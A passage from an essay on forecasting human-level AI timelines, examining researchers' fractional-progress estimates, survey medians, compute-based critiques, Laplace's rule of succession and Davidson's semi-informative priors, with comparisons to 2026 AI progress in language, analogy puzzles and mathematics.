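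Some evidence suggests that researchers no longer just repeat a customary number. The median respondent to Michie's 1972 survey expected to wait 50 years, and the median researcher in 2016 expected to wait 45. Over those 44 years, the predicted date slipped by almost 40 years. By 2024 the expected wait had fallen to 18 years. A habit of saying "twenty years" can't explain that fall, but researchers may have overreacted to a single event, since the largest drop came between the 2022 and 2023 surveys, when ChatGPT appeared.

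Applying the two most famous errors to the current median gives an illustrative range. Simon's chess forecast was too short by a factor of four, and Hut's remark about Go was too long by a factor of about five. The median forecast of researchers surveyed in December 2024 was a wait of 18 years. Dividing that wait by five gives a date of 2028, and multiplying it by four gives 2096. The range is almost certainly too wide, because it comes from forecasts that people remember for being so wrong, but it still ends before 2100. It also depends on the researchers' median, so someone who gives their judgement no weight would need another starting point, such as an estimate of how far the field has already come.

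## Can researchers' estimates of how far AI has come be turned into a date?

Hanson began collecting such estimates in August 2012. He had worked in AI from 1985 to 1993, before becoming an economist, and had just gone back to a conference on reasoning with probabilities. He was most impressed by a program that described short videos in sentences. Human judges rated 26.7% of its sentences as true and 7.9% as describing an event that mattered in the video. Hanson took this as steady progress with a long way still to go, and he tried to estimate how much time the rest would take.

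### Twenty years divided by a fraction

He put two questions to people who had spent about twenty years in one subfield of AI. He asked what share of the distance to human ability the subfield had covered in that time, and whether the pace had changed. He then assumed that the subfield would continue at its average speed. If it covered a fraction f of the distance in twenty years, the arithmetic is:

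```
whole distance:   20 / f        years
still to go:      20 / f − 20   years
```

Hanson wanted people to judge each subfield as researchers had defined it twenty years earlier. Otherwise they might choose areas that had become prominent only because something had worked there. *AI Progress Estimate* records the answers he received up to 2017. The last column of the table gives the result of applying his formula to each answer.

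| Researcher | Subfield | Asked in | Share covered in 20 years | Pace | Human level at that rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Melanie Mitchell | Analogical reasoning | 2012 | 5% | Steady | 2392 |
| Murray Shanahan | Knowledge representation | 2012 | 10% | Steady | 2192 |
| Wendy Hall | Computer-assisted training | 2013 | Under 1% | Not given | After 3993 |
| Claire Cardie | Natural language | 2013 | 20% | Not given | 2093 |
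| Boi Faltings | Constraint satisfaction | 2013 | Past human level before the period began | Not given | Already reached |
| Aaron Dollar | Robotic grasping | 2014 | Under 1% | Speeding up | After 3994 |
| Timothy Meese | Early stages of human vision | 2014 | 5% | Slowing down | 2394 |
| Francesca Rossi | Constraint reasoning | 2015 | 10% | Slowing down | 2195 |
| Margaret Boden | None in particular | 2015 | 5% | Not given | 2395 |
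| David Kelley | Big data analysis | 2015 | 5% | Speeding up in the last 2–3 years | 2395 |
| Henry Kautz | Language | 2016 | 10% | Speeding up in the last 5 years | 2196 |
| Henry Kautz | Constraint satisfaction | 2016 | At human level before the period began | Not given | Already reached |
| Jeff Legault | Robotics | 2016 | 5% | Speeding up in the last 5 years | 2396 |
| Thore Husfeldt | Explanations people can understand | 2017 | Under 0.5% | Not given | After 5997 |

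Most of the answers are between 5 and 10%, as are the estimates of Hanson and a few colleagues at the 2012 conference. In his book *The Age of Em*, he concluded that half of the subfields would reach human level in about two to four centuries. He expected a broadly capable AI to take longer, because it would probably need human-level ability in most subfields.

Some of these researchers disagreed widely about nearly the same thing. Rossi thought that constraint reasoning had come a tenth of the way to human level, while Faltings and Kautz thought that programs for constraint satisfaction had passed people decades before. Cardie and Kautz differed by a factor of two on language, which moves the estimated date by a century. Dividing by a small fraction magnifies such differences, so an answer of 1% puts human level a thousand years later than an answer of 2%. Probably nobody can tell 1% from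 2% of the way without knowing how much work remains.

The people Hanson asked in 2012 had noticed no acceleration in progress. All four researchers who reported one answered in 2014 or later, and Kelley, Kautz and Legault each placed it within the previous few years, when neural networks began winning contests like ImageNet. The formula averages progress over twenty years, so it doesn't show a change that recent.

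### The same question in a larger survey

AI Impacts put a similar question to machine-learning researchers in its 2016 survey, the one whose dated milestones Levermore later scored. The researchers named the area they had worked in longest, said how long they had worked there, and estimated how much of the distance to human ability the area had covered in that time. AI Impacts' *Surveys on fractional progress towards HLAI* extrapolates these answers in the same way as Hanson's and counts the remaining years from 2020. It assumes that human-level AI (HLAI) will arrive when the median subfield reaches human ability.

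| Group | Answers | Median years from 2020 | Date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hanson's respondents | About 15 | 372 | 2392 |
| 2016 survey, at least 20 years in the area | 8 | 142 | 2162 |
| 2016 survey, at least 10 years in the area | 38 | 86 | 2106 |
| 2016 survey, narrow areas such as robotics | 70 | 44 | 2064 |
| 2016 survey, everyone | 107 | 36 | 2056 |
| 2016 survey, machine learning as a whole | 69 | 32 | 2052 |
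| 2016 survey, under 10 years in the area | 69 | 24 | 2044 |

The method therefore gives dates from 2044 to 2392, depending on which researchers are asked. The figure of 372 years is exactly what Mitchell's answer implies. Progress of 5% in 20 years means 400 years in total, of which 20 had passed when Hanson asked her and another 8 by 2020. With about fifteen answers, one person's round number can determine the median. In the larger survey, AI Impacts counts 70 researchers in narrow areas and 69 in machine learning as a whole. Together that is more than the 107 it started with, so some answers must have been counted twice or miscounted. Researchers also put human level in machine learning as a whole twelve years sooner than in its parts, although the whole should require every part.

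Experience made the largest difference. Hanson suggested to AI Impacts that its estimates were shorter than his because he had questioned only people with at least twenty years in their field. Restricting the 2016 survey in the same way raised the median estimate from 36 years to 142, though only eight people qualified. AI Impacts suggests that most of the progress may have been recent, in which case experienced researchers' averages include many slow years that newer researchers never saw. Alternatively, newer researchers may overestimate the importance of recent progress.

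In the 2016 survey, 67% of respondents said progress had been faster in the second half of their time in the field. Four of the nine people who answered Hanson's question (44%) reported acceleration. (The summary of AI Impacts' *Hanson AI Expert Survey* mentions only one, but its table shows four.) The 67% comes mostly from people with short careers. The median respondent had worked in the field for six years, according to *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (Grace, Salvatier and colleagues, 2017), so the typical comparison was between 2010–13 and 2013–16. The median in the 2023 survey was five years, and most respondents again said the second half had been faster.

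AI Impacts also noticed that the 36-year median matched researchers' answers when they were asked directly for the year by which there would be a 50% chance of human-level AI. The match provides less support than it appears to, because researchers gave different answers when the direct question was worded differently.

### A saver who is ten percent of the way

The researcher Mark Xu, drawing on interviews with Carl Shulman, who studies the long-term future of AI, argued that the mistake is measuring progress on a linear scale. He gives the example of a savings account that starts with one dollar and grows by 10% a year. It reaches one billion dollars after about 217 years and ten billion only 24 years later. If your goal is ten billion, you could say you are 10% of the way there when you have one billion. Hanson's method would then multiply the 217 years by ten and predict a total of about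 2,170 years, nine times the actual time.

A better measure of the saver's progress is the number of times the money has grown tenfold. Going from one dollar to ten billion takes ten such steps, so the saver is a tenth of the way there at ten dollars. That takes 24 years, and multiplying by ten gives the correct total of 240 years. The choice of scale matters this much because the money grows exponentially. The compute available to AI researchers also grew exponentially, by roughly a thousandfold in the twenty years before Hanson asked his question.

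Xu and Shulman then worked out what Hanson's 372 years would involve if past trends continued. They measured compute in FLOP (floating-point operations), which are single arithmetic steps such as one multiplication.

1. The world economy grows by 3.5% a year. Over 372 years, that multiplies the money available for training the largest AI system by more than 10^5, or a hundred thousand.
2. The price of computing has fallen tenfold every 7.7 years. There are 48 such periods in 372 years, so each dollar buys 10^48 times as much.
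3. Together, these multiply the compute for one training run by about 10^53.
4. Training GPT-3, OpenAI's large language model of 2020, took about 10^23 FLOP. The largest run in 2392 would therefore use about 10^76.

This is an impossible amount. Physics sets a minimum energy for erasing one bit, about 3 × 10^−21 joules at room temperature. All the sunlight that has reached Earth in 4.5 billion years could power roughly 10^55 erasures, which is 10^21 times too few. Xu and Shulman knew that their trend would run into physical limits long before 2392, but they wanted to show how much growth Hanson's method assumes by treating the past rate as normal. They rejected the estimate because evolution produced human intelligence with far less computation.

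Xu and Shulman also concluded that if inputs grow exponentially, researchers' estimates of the share of the distance covered should rise faster over time, and fastest near the end. They compared this with evolution. Chimpanzees appeared after more than 99% of the time that evolution took to produce humans, and human brains are less than ten times the size of theirs, but few people would say that a program with a chimpanzee's abilities was 90% of the way to human level.

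The savings example also helps explain why veterans gave longer estimates. Suppose a subfield's ability doubles every five years and has just reached a tenth of human level. At that rate, it will reach human level in under 17 years. A researcher who joined twenty years ago has seen it rise from 0.6% to 10%, and Hanson's formula turns her accurate estimate of that progress into a wait of 192 years. For a colleague who joined five years ago, when it was at 5%, the formula gives 90 years. Both waits are far too long, and the veteran's is about twice the newcomer's. The gap in the 2016 survey was nearly sixfold, so newcomers may also have overrated the progress they had seen.

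### If compute is not the limit

The calculation counts against Hanson only if more compute brings AI closer to human ability. Someone who thinks the field lacks ideas can accept the figure of 10^76 FLOP, because on that view researchers in 2392 would have far more compute than they needed and still be missing an insight. Many researchers do think something is missing. Playtech reports that in the Cybernews poll, only 19% of respondents thought present methods were enough, and another 26% thought they might be.

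Researchers do not credit compute alone for past progress either. In its 2023 survey, AI Impacts asked how much slower AI would have advanced over the previous decade if any one of five inputs had been halved. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reports that respondents expected the largest slowdown from halving the fall in computing costs, and the smallest from halving researchers' effort or progress in algorithms. But the answers were fairly even across all five inputs, which the survey team took as evidence against the common view that cheap computing is the dominant cause of progress. The team also suspected that some respondents had misunderstood the question, since surprisingly many answered 0% or 100%.

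Even if ideas are the limit, an estimate of 5% progress in twenty years can be turned into a date only if ideas arrive at a steady rate, and the long gap between backpropagation and AlexNet suggests that they don't.

Hanson has leaned towards the view that hardware sets the pace of AI progress, although in 1998 he pressed Moravec to prove it. He has suggested there may always be plenty of good ideas for algorithms, most of which people cannot explore until computers improve. He has also measured the remaining distance in economic growth, at about twenty doublings over three centuries. In *The Age of Em*, computer emulations of human brains do most of the work and the economy might double every month, so ten of those doublings would take ten months. His "centuries" therefore stand for an amount of growth, converted to years at today's rate. This answers the complaint that he ignored inputs,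 but it implies that the remaining progress needs something like Xu and Shulman's impossible total.

A stronger reply is that the 372-year figure comes from one informal sample. Repeating the calculation with the eight veterans' figure of 142 years gives about 10^43 FLOP, which Xu and Shulman considered more arguable but still extremely high, about as much as evolution might have used. The 36-year median gives roughly 10^28 FLOP, a hundred thousand times GPT-3's total, which physics does not rule out. Xu and Shulman still had doubts about this estimate because compute in the largest runs had been growing about tenfold a year, far faster than economic growth or falling computer prices could sustain for thirty years, so the rate of progress measured during that period might not last.

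The AI100 panel, an international committee that reviews the field every five years, now sees signs of such a limit. The panel credits the main advances of the past five years to more compute and data, and says that this approach is running into shortages of both (summarized in Smith 2026, *AI100 Longitudinal Study Examines How AI Has Entered the Mainstream*).

Extrapolating exponentially instead of linearly does not produce a reliable date either. Suppose that ability had risen in proportion to compute, and that compute had grown a thousandfold every twenty years. A subfield at 5% of human level in 2012 would have needed twenty times as much compute to reach human level, which would have taken less than nine years. A subfield at 10% would have taken less than seven. Hanson got 2192 to 2392 by extrapolating linearly from the same estimates. The exponential calculation gives 2019 to 2021,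 and those years passed without human-level AI. AI researchers know roughly how fast compute has grown, but they don't know how much human-level AI requires.

### Language and analogy in late 2026

The answers Hanson collected are now between nine and fourteen years old, so we can compare them with what has happened. Cardie's estimate of the pace would put language programs a third of the way to human ability in 2026, and Kautz's would put them at 15%. In 2014 Peter Norvig told Hanson that speech recognition and machine translation had gone from unusable to usable in twenty years, but that answering deeper questions was still far off. Language models now answer such questions on almost any subject, and the same models write software and prove theorems. Smith lists mathematics and software development among the fields that AI is already transforming, though people had thought them beyond its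 reach.

The models still invent facts, and the *AI Index Report 2026*, a yearly review from Stanford's institute for human-centred AI, points to a gap between how much text a model can take in at once and how deeply it understands that text. These faults are serious, but a program only 15%, or even a third, of the way from 1990s language software to human ability probably could not do what these models do.

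Mitchell's 5% estimate for analogy has held up no better. Her best-known work, with Douglas Hofstadter, was Copycat, a program that solved letter-string puzzles such as "If abc changes to abd, what should ijk change to?" Ordinary language models could solve most such puzzles within about ten years of her estimate. The researcher François Chollet devised a harder test of the same general skill, ARC-AGI. In its early versions, the solver sees a few pairs of coloured grids and must infer the rule that turns one grid of each pair into the other, then apply it to a new grid. In ARC-AGI-3, released in March 2026, the solver enters a small game with no stated rules or goal and must find out what to do by playing. ARC Prize's *Leaderboard*, from the foundation that runs the tests, describes this as a move from passive "fluid intelligence" to adapting on the fly.

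Scores rose quickly on both ARC-AGI-2 and ARC-AGI-3. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the 2026 contest winner solved 91.25% of the private ARC-AGI-2 puzzles, compared with 24.03% for the previous year's winner, and that three other teams also passed 85%. On ARC-AGI-3, ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports a score of 62.7% for that model in September 2026, at a cost of $26,000. Faisal reports that a later version, GPT-6.2 Astra, reached 100% with a special setup.

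A model's score depends heavily on how the software running it handles memory. ARC Prize's standard software carries forward only the notes the model saves. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) describes running an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, in software that preserved its reasoning and compressed its history when it grew too long. In one game, no leading model had got past the first level with the standard software, but GPT-5.6 Sol finished all six levels with OpenAI's. OpenAI has an obvious interest in software that suits its models.

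These tests also cover only a small part of what Mitchell was judging. A grid puzzle has one right answer, and everything relevant is on the page. A lawyer who sees that a new dispute resembles an old one in an unexpected way has to find the relevant facts herself, as McCarthy's examiner did with the barometer. The contest teams had spent years preparing for puzzles of a known format. So a rise from 24% to 91% in a year is strong evidence that the old pace no longer holds, but it doesn't mean that machines covered two thirds of the distance to human skill at analogy.

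### Manipulation and vision

Dollar's estimate has held up best. He said that robotic grasping had come less than 1% of the way in twenty years, though with noticeable acceleration. The researchers in 2016 were too optimistic in expecting a laundry-folding robot by about 2022. The 2023 AI Impacts survey still listed laundry as a task for the coming decade, and its respondents estimated that a robot able to install the wiring in a new house was 17 years away. Robots have improved since then, and Dollar's figure may now be too low. But nobody has a scale to check it against, and no robot yet handles unfamiliar objects as people do.

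Vision is harder to score, because Hanson's list contains no estimate for it. Meese's 5% sometimes stands in for one, but he studies how people see, so his answer concerns how well scientists understand the human eye and brain. By 2015 computer vision programs were beating Karpathy at sorting photographs, but their abilities remain uneven. The Decoder's *Stanford's AI Index 2026 shows rapid progress, growing safety concerns* reports that a leading model could read the time from an analog clock only 50.1% of the time. Any estimate of how much of human vision AI has matched would depend on how much weight researchers give to tasks like reading clocks.

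The median subfield may be the wrong thing to watch, because some subfields can reach human level without helping the rest, and others can turn out to be unnecessary for general AI. Programs for constraint satisfaction surpassed people decades ago without bringing general AI any closer. Researchers in knowledge representation, Shanahan's field, design formal ways to store what a program knows, but language models acquired a great deal of everyday knowledge from text before that work was finished.

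Hanson has since moved his date earlier but remains cautious. In *When will computers be smarter than humans?*, written when GPT-3 was still in the news, he put even odds on human-level AI by about 2150 and was fairly sure that it wouldn't arrive within thirty years. As a student in 1983, he had read about impressive AI programs, concluded that human-level AI was near, and left for Silicon Valley. He now thinks that there have been such demonstrations every decade since 1950 and that people are "quite bad at judging distances in this terrain". If he is right, his respondents' estimates of how far AI had come are unreliable too.

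He preferred to watch how much the economy pays for AI compared with human labour, a share he described as very low and rising very slowly. The share is still very low. At the end of 2025, the combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI was about 0.03% of a world economy of more than $100 trillion. But that revenue had grown much faster than AI Digest's forecasters expected, so the share is no longer rising very slowly.

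## What does a long run of failure say about the chance of success next year?

Hanson's method depends on estimates of how far AI has come, and researchers' estimates differ widely. The argument from elapsed years needs only the number of failed years, which is forty for the period from 1960 to 2000. Probability theory gives a way to calculate how much those forty years lower the chance of success next year, and whether they support a wait of "centuries".

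### Laplace's rule of succession

The French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace worked out the standard answer in the eighteenth century. He asked how likely a person should think it is that the sun will rise tomorrow if she knows only that it has risen every day so far. He assumed that each day is a trial with the same chance of success, and that before the first day she considers every value of that chance, from 0 to 1, equally likely. The same assumptions work for a run of failures, and the result needs no calculus.

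1. Pick a point at random on a line from 0 to 1 and call it the mark. Its distance from the left end is p, the unknown chance of success in any one year.
2. For each year, pick another point at random on the line. The year is a success if its point lands to the left of the mark, which happens with probability p.
3. If n years have all failed, the mark is the leftmost of n + 1 points. Each point is equally likely to be the leftmost, so this has a probability of 1/(n + 1).
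4. By the same reasoning, n + 1 failures in a row have a probability of 1/(n + 2).
5. Dividing the second figure by the first gives the chance that the next year fails too, (n + 1)/(n + 2). The chance that it succeeds is therefore 1/(n + 2).

After forty years of failure, the chance of success next year is 1 in 42, or 2.4%. The same steps show that after n years of failure, the chance of failing in all of the next m years is (n + 1)/(n + m + 1). This equals one half when m is n + 1, so after forty years of failure the median further wait is 41 years.

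A forecaster in 2000 who counted from 1960 would therefore have given even odds of human-level AI by 2041, a 29% chance of a wait of more than a century, and a 17% chance of a wait of more than two centuries. A 17% chance is not negligible, but it is far too low to justify "probably centuries". The 2041 date is one year earlier than the 2042 that AI researchers gave in the latest AI Impacts survey, but this is a coincidence because the rule uses nothing that researchers know about AI.

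Each further year of failure moves the rule's date two years later. If nobody succeeds by the end of 2026, the count of failures will be 66, the median further wait will be 67 years, and the date will be 2093.

### The first year and the length of a trial

Before any trials, n is 0 and Laplace's rule gives a one-half chance of success. Applied at Dartmouth in 1956, it would have given even odds of human-level AI within a year and a 91% chance within ten. No one there was that hopeful. People already knew that ambitious research projects hardly ever succeed in their first year, but the rule doesn't take this into account. In Laplace's calculation, the forty failures mostly correct a starting estimate that was far too high.

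The answer also depends on what counts as one trial. Nothing in the history of AI makes a year a more natural unit than a month or a decade.

| Length of one trial | Chance of success in the first ten years | Chance in the next ten years, after forty failed years | Median further wait after forty failed years |
|---|---|---|---|
| One month | 99.2% | 20.0% | 40.1 years |
| One year | 90.9% | 19.6% | 41 years |
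| Two years | 83.3% | 19.2% | 42 years |
| Ten years | 50.0% | 16.7% | 50 years |

The choice of trial length matters a lot at the start and much less after forty years, unless the trials are very long. Sevilla and Erdil (2022), in *A time-invariant version of Laplace's rule*, published by Epoch AI, illustrate the problem with two seismologists whose region has had no earthquake for a decade. One treats the decade as a single trial and gives a 2 in 3 chance that the next decade will also be quiet. The other, her assistant, counts ten yearly trials and gets 11 in 21, or 52%. They disagree despite having the same data because, before looking at it, she gave a quiet decade a 1 in 2 chance and he gave it 1 in 11.

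Sevilla and Erdil solve this by cutting the record into shorter and shorter trials until the answer stops changing. If T years have passed without a success, the chance of t more years without one becomes:

```
1 / (1 + t/T)   =   T / (T + t)
```

After forty years of failure, this gives a 1 in 41 chance of success next year and a median further wait of forty years. In general, the median further wait equals the time already passed.

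The new formula gives the same answer in months as in years, but it doesn't reduce the optimism at the start. Shorter trials make that worse by pushing the chance of success in the first decade towards certainty. To get the formula, Sevilla and Erdil also had to add one imaginary success to the record. Without it, their preferred starting assumption, which treats every unit of time alike, gives no chance of ever succeeding when there have been no successes so far. The addition hardly matters for something like earthquakes, which have a long record of real occurrences. Human-level AI has no real successes, so the figure of forty years depends on the imaginary one. They warn that the rule is a poor guide where people have good reason to expect a long wait and the record is still short.

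### Davidson's four inputs

Davidson (2021), in *Semi-informative priors over AI timelines*, a report for Open Philanthropy, tried to build that good reason into the calculation. He counted AI as having succeeded once a program, or a set of programs, could do virtually any cognitive task as well as any human for no more money. He then asked what someone should believe in 2021 if they had gone into isolation in 1956 and received only a yearly note of how much time, research and compute had gone into AI, and whether it had succeeded.

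Davidson noticed that Laplace's calculation contains four choices that someone could make differently:

- The first-trial probability is the chance of success on the very first attempt. Laplace's value is 1 in 2.
- The number of virtual successes controls how firmly the forecaster holds to that first estimate as failures come in. Laplace's value is 1.
- The start date decides which failures count. For AI the obvious choice is 1956.
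- The definition of a trial can be a year, an amount of research or an amount of compute.

If the first-trial probability is 1/N, the number of virtual successes is v, and n trials have failed, the chance that the next one succeeds is:

```
1 / (N + n/v)
```

With N = 2 and v = 1, this is Laplace's rule again.

Virtual successes are easiest to picture as successes in imaginary trials held before the real ones. A first-trial probability of 1 in 300 with one virtual success is like having watched 300 trials, one of which succeeded. After 40 real failures, the total is one success in 340 trials, so the chance of success next year is 1 in 340, or 0.29%. With one virtual success, the median further wait is always N + n − 1 trials, where N is the number of imaginary trials and n is the number of real failures. Here that is 339 years.

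With ten virtual successes, the forecaster starts with 3,000 imaginary trials, so the same forty failures lower the estimate only to 1 in 304. With half a virtual success, they lower it to 1 in 380. Davidson preferred a value between 0.5 and 1, after considering how a sensible person would update an initial estimate of 1 in 100. With 0.1 virtual successes, fifty years of failure, which would not be very surprising, would cut her estimate to 1 in 600, which he thought was an overreaction. With ten, a full century of failure would cut it only to 1 in 110, which he thought was too small a change.

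A figure of 339 years does sound like "centuries". But the wait was already 299 years before anyone had failed at anything:

| First-trial probability | Median wait at the start | Chance next year, after forty failures | Median further wait after forty failures | Chance within the next fifty years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 2 (Laplace) | 1 year | 1 in 42 | 41 years | 55% |
| 1 in 50 | 49 years | 1 in 90 | 89 years | 36% |
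| 1 in 100 | 99 years | 1 in 140 | 139 years | 26% |
| 1 in 300 | 299 years | 1 in 340 | 339 years | 13% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 999 years | 1 in 1,040 | 1,039 years | 5% |

In every row, forty failed years add exactly forty years to the median wait. A person who thinks in 2000 that human-level AI is centuries away must therefore have thought much the same in 1960. The failures are strong evidence against predictions of quick success like Simon's, but weak evidence for a wait of centuries, since decades of failure are nearly as likely if the true wait is 150 years as if it is 500. Davidson reached the same conclusion from his own calculations, and said that a very low chance in the near future has to come from a low first-trial probability.

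### Choosing the first guess

The answer now depends on a number that nobody can observe, so Davidson looked for reference classes, which are sets of past cases similar enough to AI to supply a base rate. He used four and called all of the resulting arguments fairly weak.

| Reference class | What he took from it | First-trial probability |
|---|---|---|
| Ambitious technologies that a serious scientific field set out to build | 11 successful examples, with a median of 75 years | Above 1 in 3,000; 1 in 300 as a cautious estimate, 1 in 50 as a hopeful one |
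| Transformative technologies that scientists were trying to build in 2020 | About ten exist, and fewer than half of one should arrive in a decade | Below 1 in 100 |
| Developments that transformed work and society | Perhaps two in all of history | Below 1 in 130 |
| Notable mathematical conjectures | About 1 in 170 gets solved each year | About 1 in 170 |

He thought the first class was the most relevant and the conjectures the least. The first class also has the clearest bias, because its list of 11 successes leaves out the fields that never succeeded. A technology begun in 1956 that took the list's median of 75 years would arrive in 2031. To allow for the missing failures, he supposed that a field like AI has a 25% chance of reaching its main goal within a century, which gives a first-trial probability of 1 in 300. He used that as his central estimate, with a range from 1 in 1,000 to 1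 in 100. He acknowledged that another careful person could easily choose a number three times as high or as low.

The start date matters less than one might expect, provided that early years count for less than modern ones. People have arguably wanted to automate their work since civilization began, so one could count failures from 5000 BC instead of 1956. With a first-trial probability of 1 in 300, this cuts the chance of success between 2021 and 2036 from 4.2% to 0.22%, but only if an ancient year counts as much as a modern one. When Davidson weighted each year by world population, economic growth or technical progress, the whole period before 1956 was equivalent to between 139 and 220 modern years, and the chance was about 3%.

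### Counting research or compute instead of years

Moravec complained that in the slow decades, a year with little computing power was hardly an attempt at all. Sevilla and Erdil's formula can account for this if T measures total effort so far, for example in researcher-years, instead of time. The chance of no success while researchers add a further amount t is still T/(T + t), which falls to one half when t equals T and the total has doubled. If the total grows exponentially, the median wait is therefore one doubling time, however long the failure has lasted.

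Davidson estimated the growth of AI research from the number of refereed papers, which had risen by about 11% a year for twenty years. Because a total growing at that rate doubles in less than seven years, a forecaster using this version of the formula in 2000 would have expected even odds of success by about 2007. By 2026, the total would have grown fifteenfold at that rate, and the formula gives only a 1 in 15 chance of no success during such an increase. Either the field has been unlucky or the formula is too optimistic. The second is much more plausible, because the formula again makes no allowance for a task that looked hard from the beginning.

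For a related reason, Davidson rejected giving each researcher-year an equal chance of success. Under that assumption, after a thousand years of failure with exponentially growing effort, a forecaster would still be as confident about next year as she had ever been. He instead gave an equal chance to each 1% increase in total researcher-years, so going from 1,000 to 1,010 counts as much as going from 100,000 to 101,000. This reflects uncertainty about how much effort the task needs, since an estimate could be wrong by a factor of a thousand.

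To set the chance of success at each step, he assumed that his estimate of 1 in 300 a year suited a field growing at 4.3% a year, the average for American research from 1930 to 2014. AI research, growing at 11% a year, goes through about 2.5 times as many steps in a year. The 64 years from 1956 to 2020 then count as about 159 years of failure at the ordinary growth rate, and the 16 years to 2036 count as about 40 more. The chance of success by 2036 is 40/(299 + 159 + 40), or 8%, twice the figure from counting calendar years. For a forecaster in 2000 with the same first estimate, and the same growth before and after, the median wait falls from 339 years to about 160.

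The same method works with compute, counting each 1% increase in the largest amount used to train any one system as a trial. Davidson counted from what one dollar would buy in 1956 to GPT-3, which cost about $4.6 million to train. He treated about five doublings of compute as equal to one doubling of research, because better algorithms had cut the compute needed for a given score on ImageNet 44-fold, which is about five and a half halvings, over seven years in which the research total roughly doubled. That gave a 7% chance by 2036 if the largest training run then cost $100 million, and 13% if it cost $100 billion. Estimates based on the computation that brains and evolution have used raised his central figure for compute to 15%.

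Davidson's overall forecast averaged these methods, giving less weight to any that had made success before 2020 likely, and assigned a 10% chance that human-level AI is impossible. This produced an 8% chance of human-level AI by 2036, with a range from 1% to 18%, and a 20% chance by 2100. Epoch AI's *Grokking "Semi-informative priors over AI timelines"* (2022), a summary of the framework, gives a 10% chance by about 2044 and a median later than 2100. Davidson also calculated that the chance by 2036 would fall to 4.6% if the AI of the early 2020s was plainly too weak for success by 2025.

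These forecasts use no information about AI except its budget, and Davidson offered them as a starting point to adjust. In 2021 he thought the obvious adjustment was to lower them for the next few years, since the best systems were far from human ability. Someone adjusting them in 2026, when programs can write software and prove theorems, would probably raise them.

### Does AI have a first trial?

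A forecast that treats each year of AI research as a trial with the same unknown chance of success depends on the chance assigned to the first trial. Assigning that chance makes little sense, because no researcher in 1956 made an attempt at human-level AI that could have worked. The chance of success also changes over time, because each year's work builds on the last. A new technology is usually impossible until the last missing piece appears, after which several people may succeed at almost the same time.

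The assumption of a constant chance of success fits only part of the history of the electric light. Thomas Edison's team tested thousands of plant fibres as filaments, and each test may well have had about the same small chance of working. But Edison could run that search only because chemists had invented the battery, engineers had built generators, and other inventors had spent decades on bulbs that burned out. An inventor testing filaments in 1700 would have had no chance of success.

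The simplest of Davidson's three replies is to move the start date to a time when success had become possible, but the chance of success would still jump from zero to its full value all at once.

His second reply is a model in which AI needs several independent breakthroughs, each with its own first-trial probability, so success is nearly impossible in the early years and becomes more likely later. He compared this model with the simple one, giving both the same chance of success within the first century. With a first-trial probability of 1 in 300, the chance by 2036 was 4.2% in the simple model, 5.4% with two breakthroughs and 6.9% with a hundred. When the breakthroughs had to come in a fixed order, the results after about fifty years were still within a factor of two of the simple model's.

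These models agree because none of them includes information on how many breakthroughs are left. For all the forecaster knows, only one remains. If she knew that three independent breakthroughs were missing, and that researchers had worked on each since 1956 without success, the chance of achieving all three by 2036 would be under 1%, even with Laplace's generous first guess for each. Someone who agrees with Marcus that learned systems lack something essential has a reason to move towards that figure, provided they can say how many things are missing.

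His third reply is that the framework doesn't need trials, because it is equivalent to a probability distribution over the total number of years the task will take. With one virtual success and N = 300, that distribution puts half the probability before year 299 and 20% after year 1,200. A forecaster can judge whether this is reasonable without thinking of research as a series of trials. Davidson argues that any other sensible distribution with the same chance of success in the first century would change the answer for 2036 by less than a factor of two.

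This resolves the complaint about constant chances. The other half of the objection still holds, because the result is a judgement about how long such projects take, which depends little on the forty failures.

### How long mathematical conjectures stay open

Mathematics has the best data on long-unsolved problems. AI Impacts' *Resolutions of mathematical conjectures over time* took the conjectures it found on Wikipedia in 2014, recorded when mathematicians proposed each one and when they settled it, if they had, and updated the list in 2020. After accounting for the problems still open, it found that the time to a solution fitted an exponential curve with a half-life of about 100 years.

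A constant chance of success each year, here about 1 in 145, produces an exponential curve. If every conjecture has that same chance, a run of failures doesn't change the chance of success next year. A conjecture open for forty years and one open for three hundred both have a median further wait of a century. Laplace's rule gives 41 years for the first and 301 for the second, which are much too short and much too long respectively. In Davidson's terms, the exponential curve corresponds to an unlimited number of virtual successes.

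It is a little surprising that the yearly chance of solving a conjecture did not fall over time, since mathematicians should solve the easy ones first and leave the harder ones. Perhaps it did not fall because the number of mathematicians kept growing, or because they had better tools. AI Impacts also warns that the data are probably biased. Wikipedia has articles on conjectures that became famous, often by resisting proof for a long time, and few on those that were settled within a month.

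The events of 2026 make it harder to believe that the chance of success stays the same from year to year. Quanta Magazine (2026) reports that on 1 August OpenAI announced ten mathematical advances by Astra, a model it had not yet released, including solutions to three problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős. Many mathematicians described developments like these as a phase transition in what AI can do in mathematics. If they are right, the old half-life is a poor guide to the next few decades, because it is based on years before the new tool existed.

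The mathematician Terence Tao was more cautious in the spring. In Quanta Magazine's *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived* (2026), he described the models as good at searching long lists of problems for easy ones, and warned of "scattered successes among a big sea of unreported failures". Some of these problems had probably stayed open because few people had worked on them, so their years on a list hardly count as trials. The same is true of the years after 1966 for machine translation in America, because most of the research had stopped.

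### Flight and fusion

People who distrust arguments from past failure often cite powered flight. The English engineer George Cayley sketched a fixed-wing aircraft in 1799, and the Wright brothers made the first powered flight in December 1903. Two months earlier, the New York Times had suggested that a working flying machine might take between one million and ten million years. If every year from 1799 through 1902 counts as a failure, Laplace's rule gives a 1 in 106 chance of success in 1903.

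One success after a long wait does not refute the rule, which allows for success in about one in every hundred such cases. It is fairer to test the rule over the whole period. The time-invariant rule sets the median further wait equal to the time already gone, so for any quest that eventually succeeds, its dates are too early during the first half and too late during the second. For flight, the dates went from too early to too late in 1851. People could not have known that at the time, just as we don't know which half AI is in.

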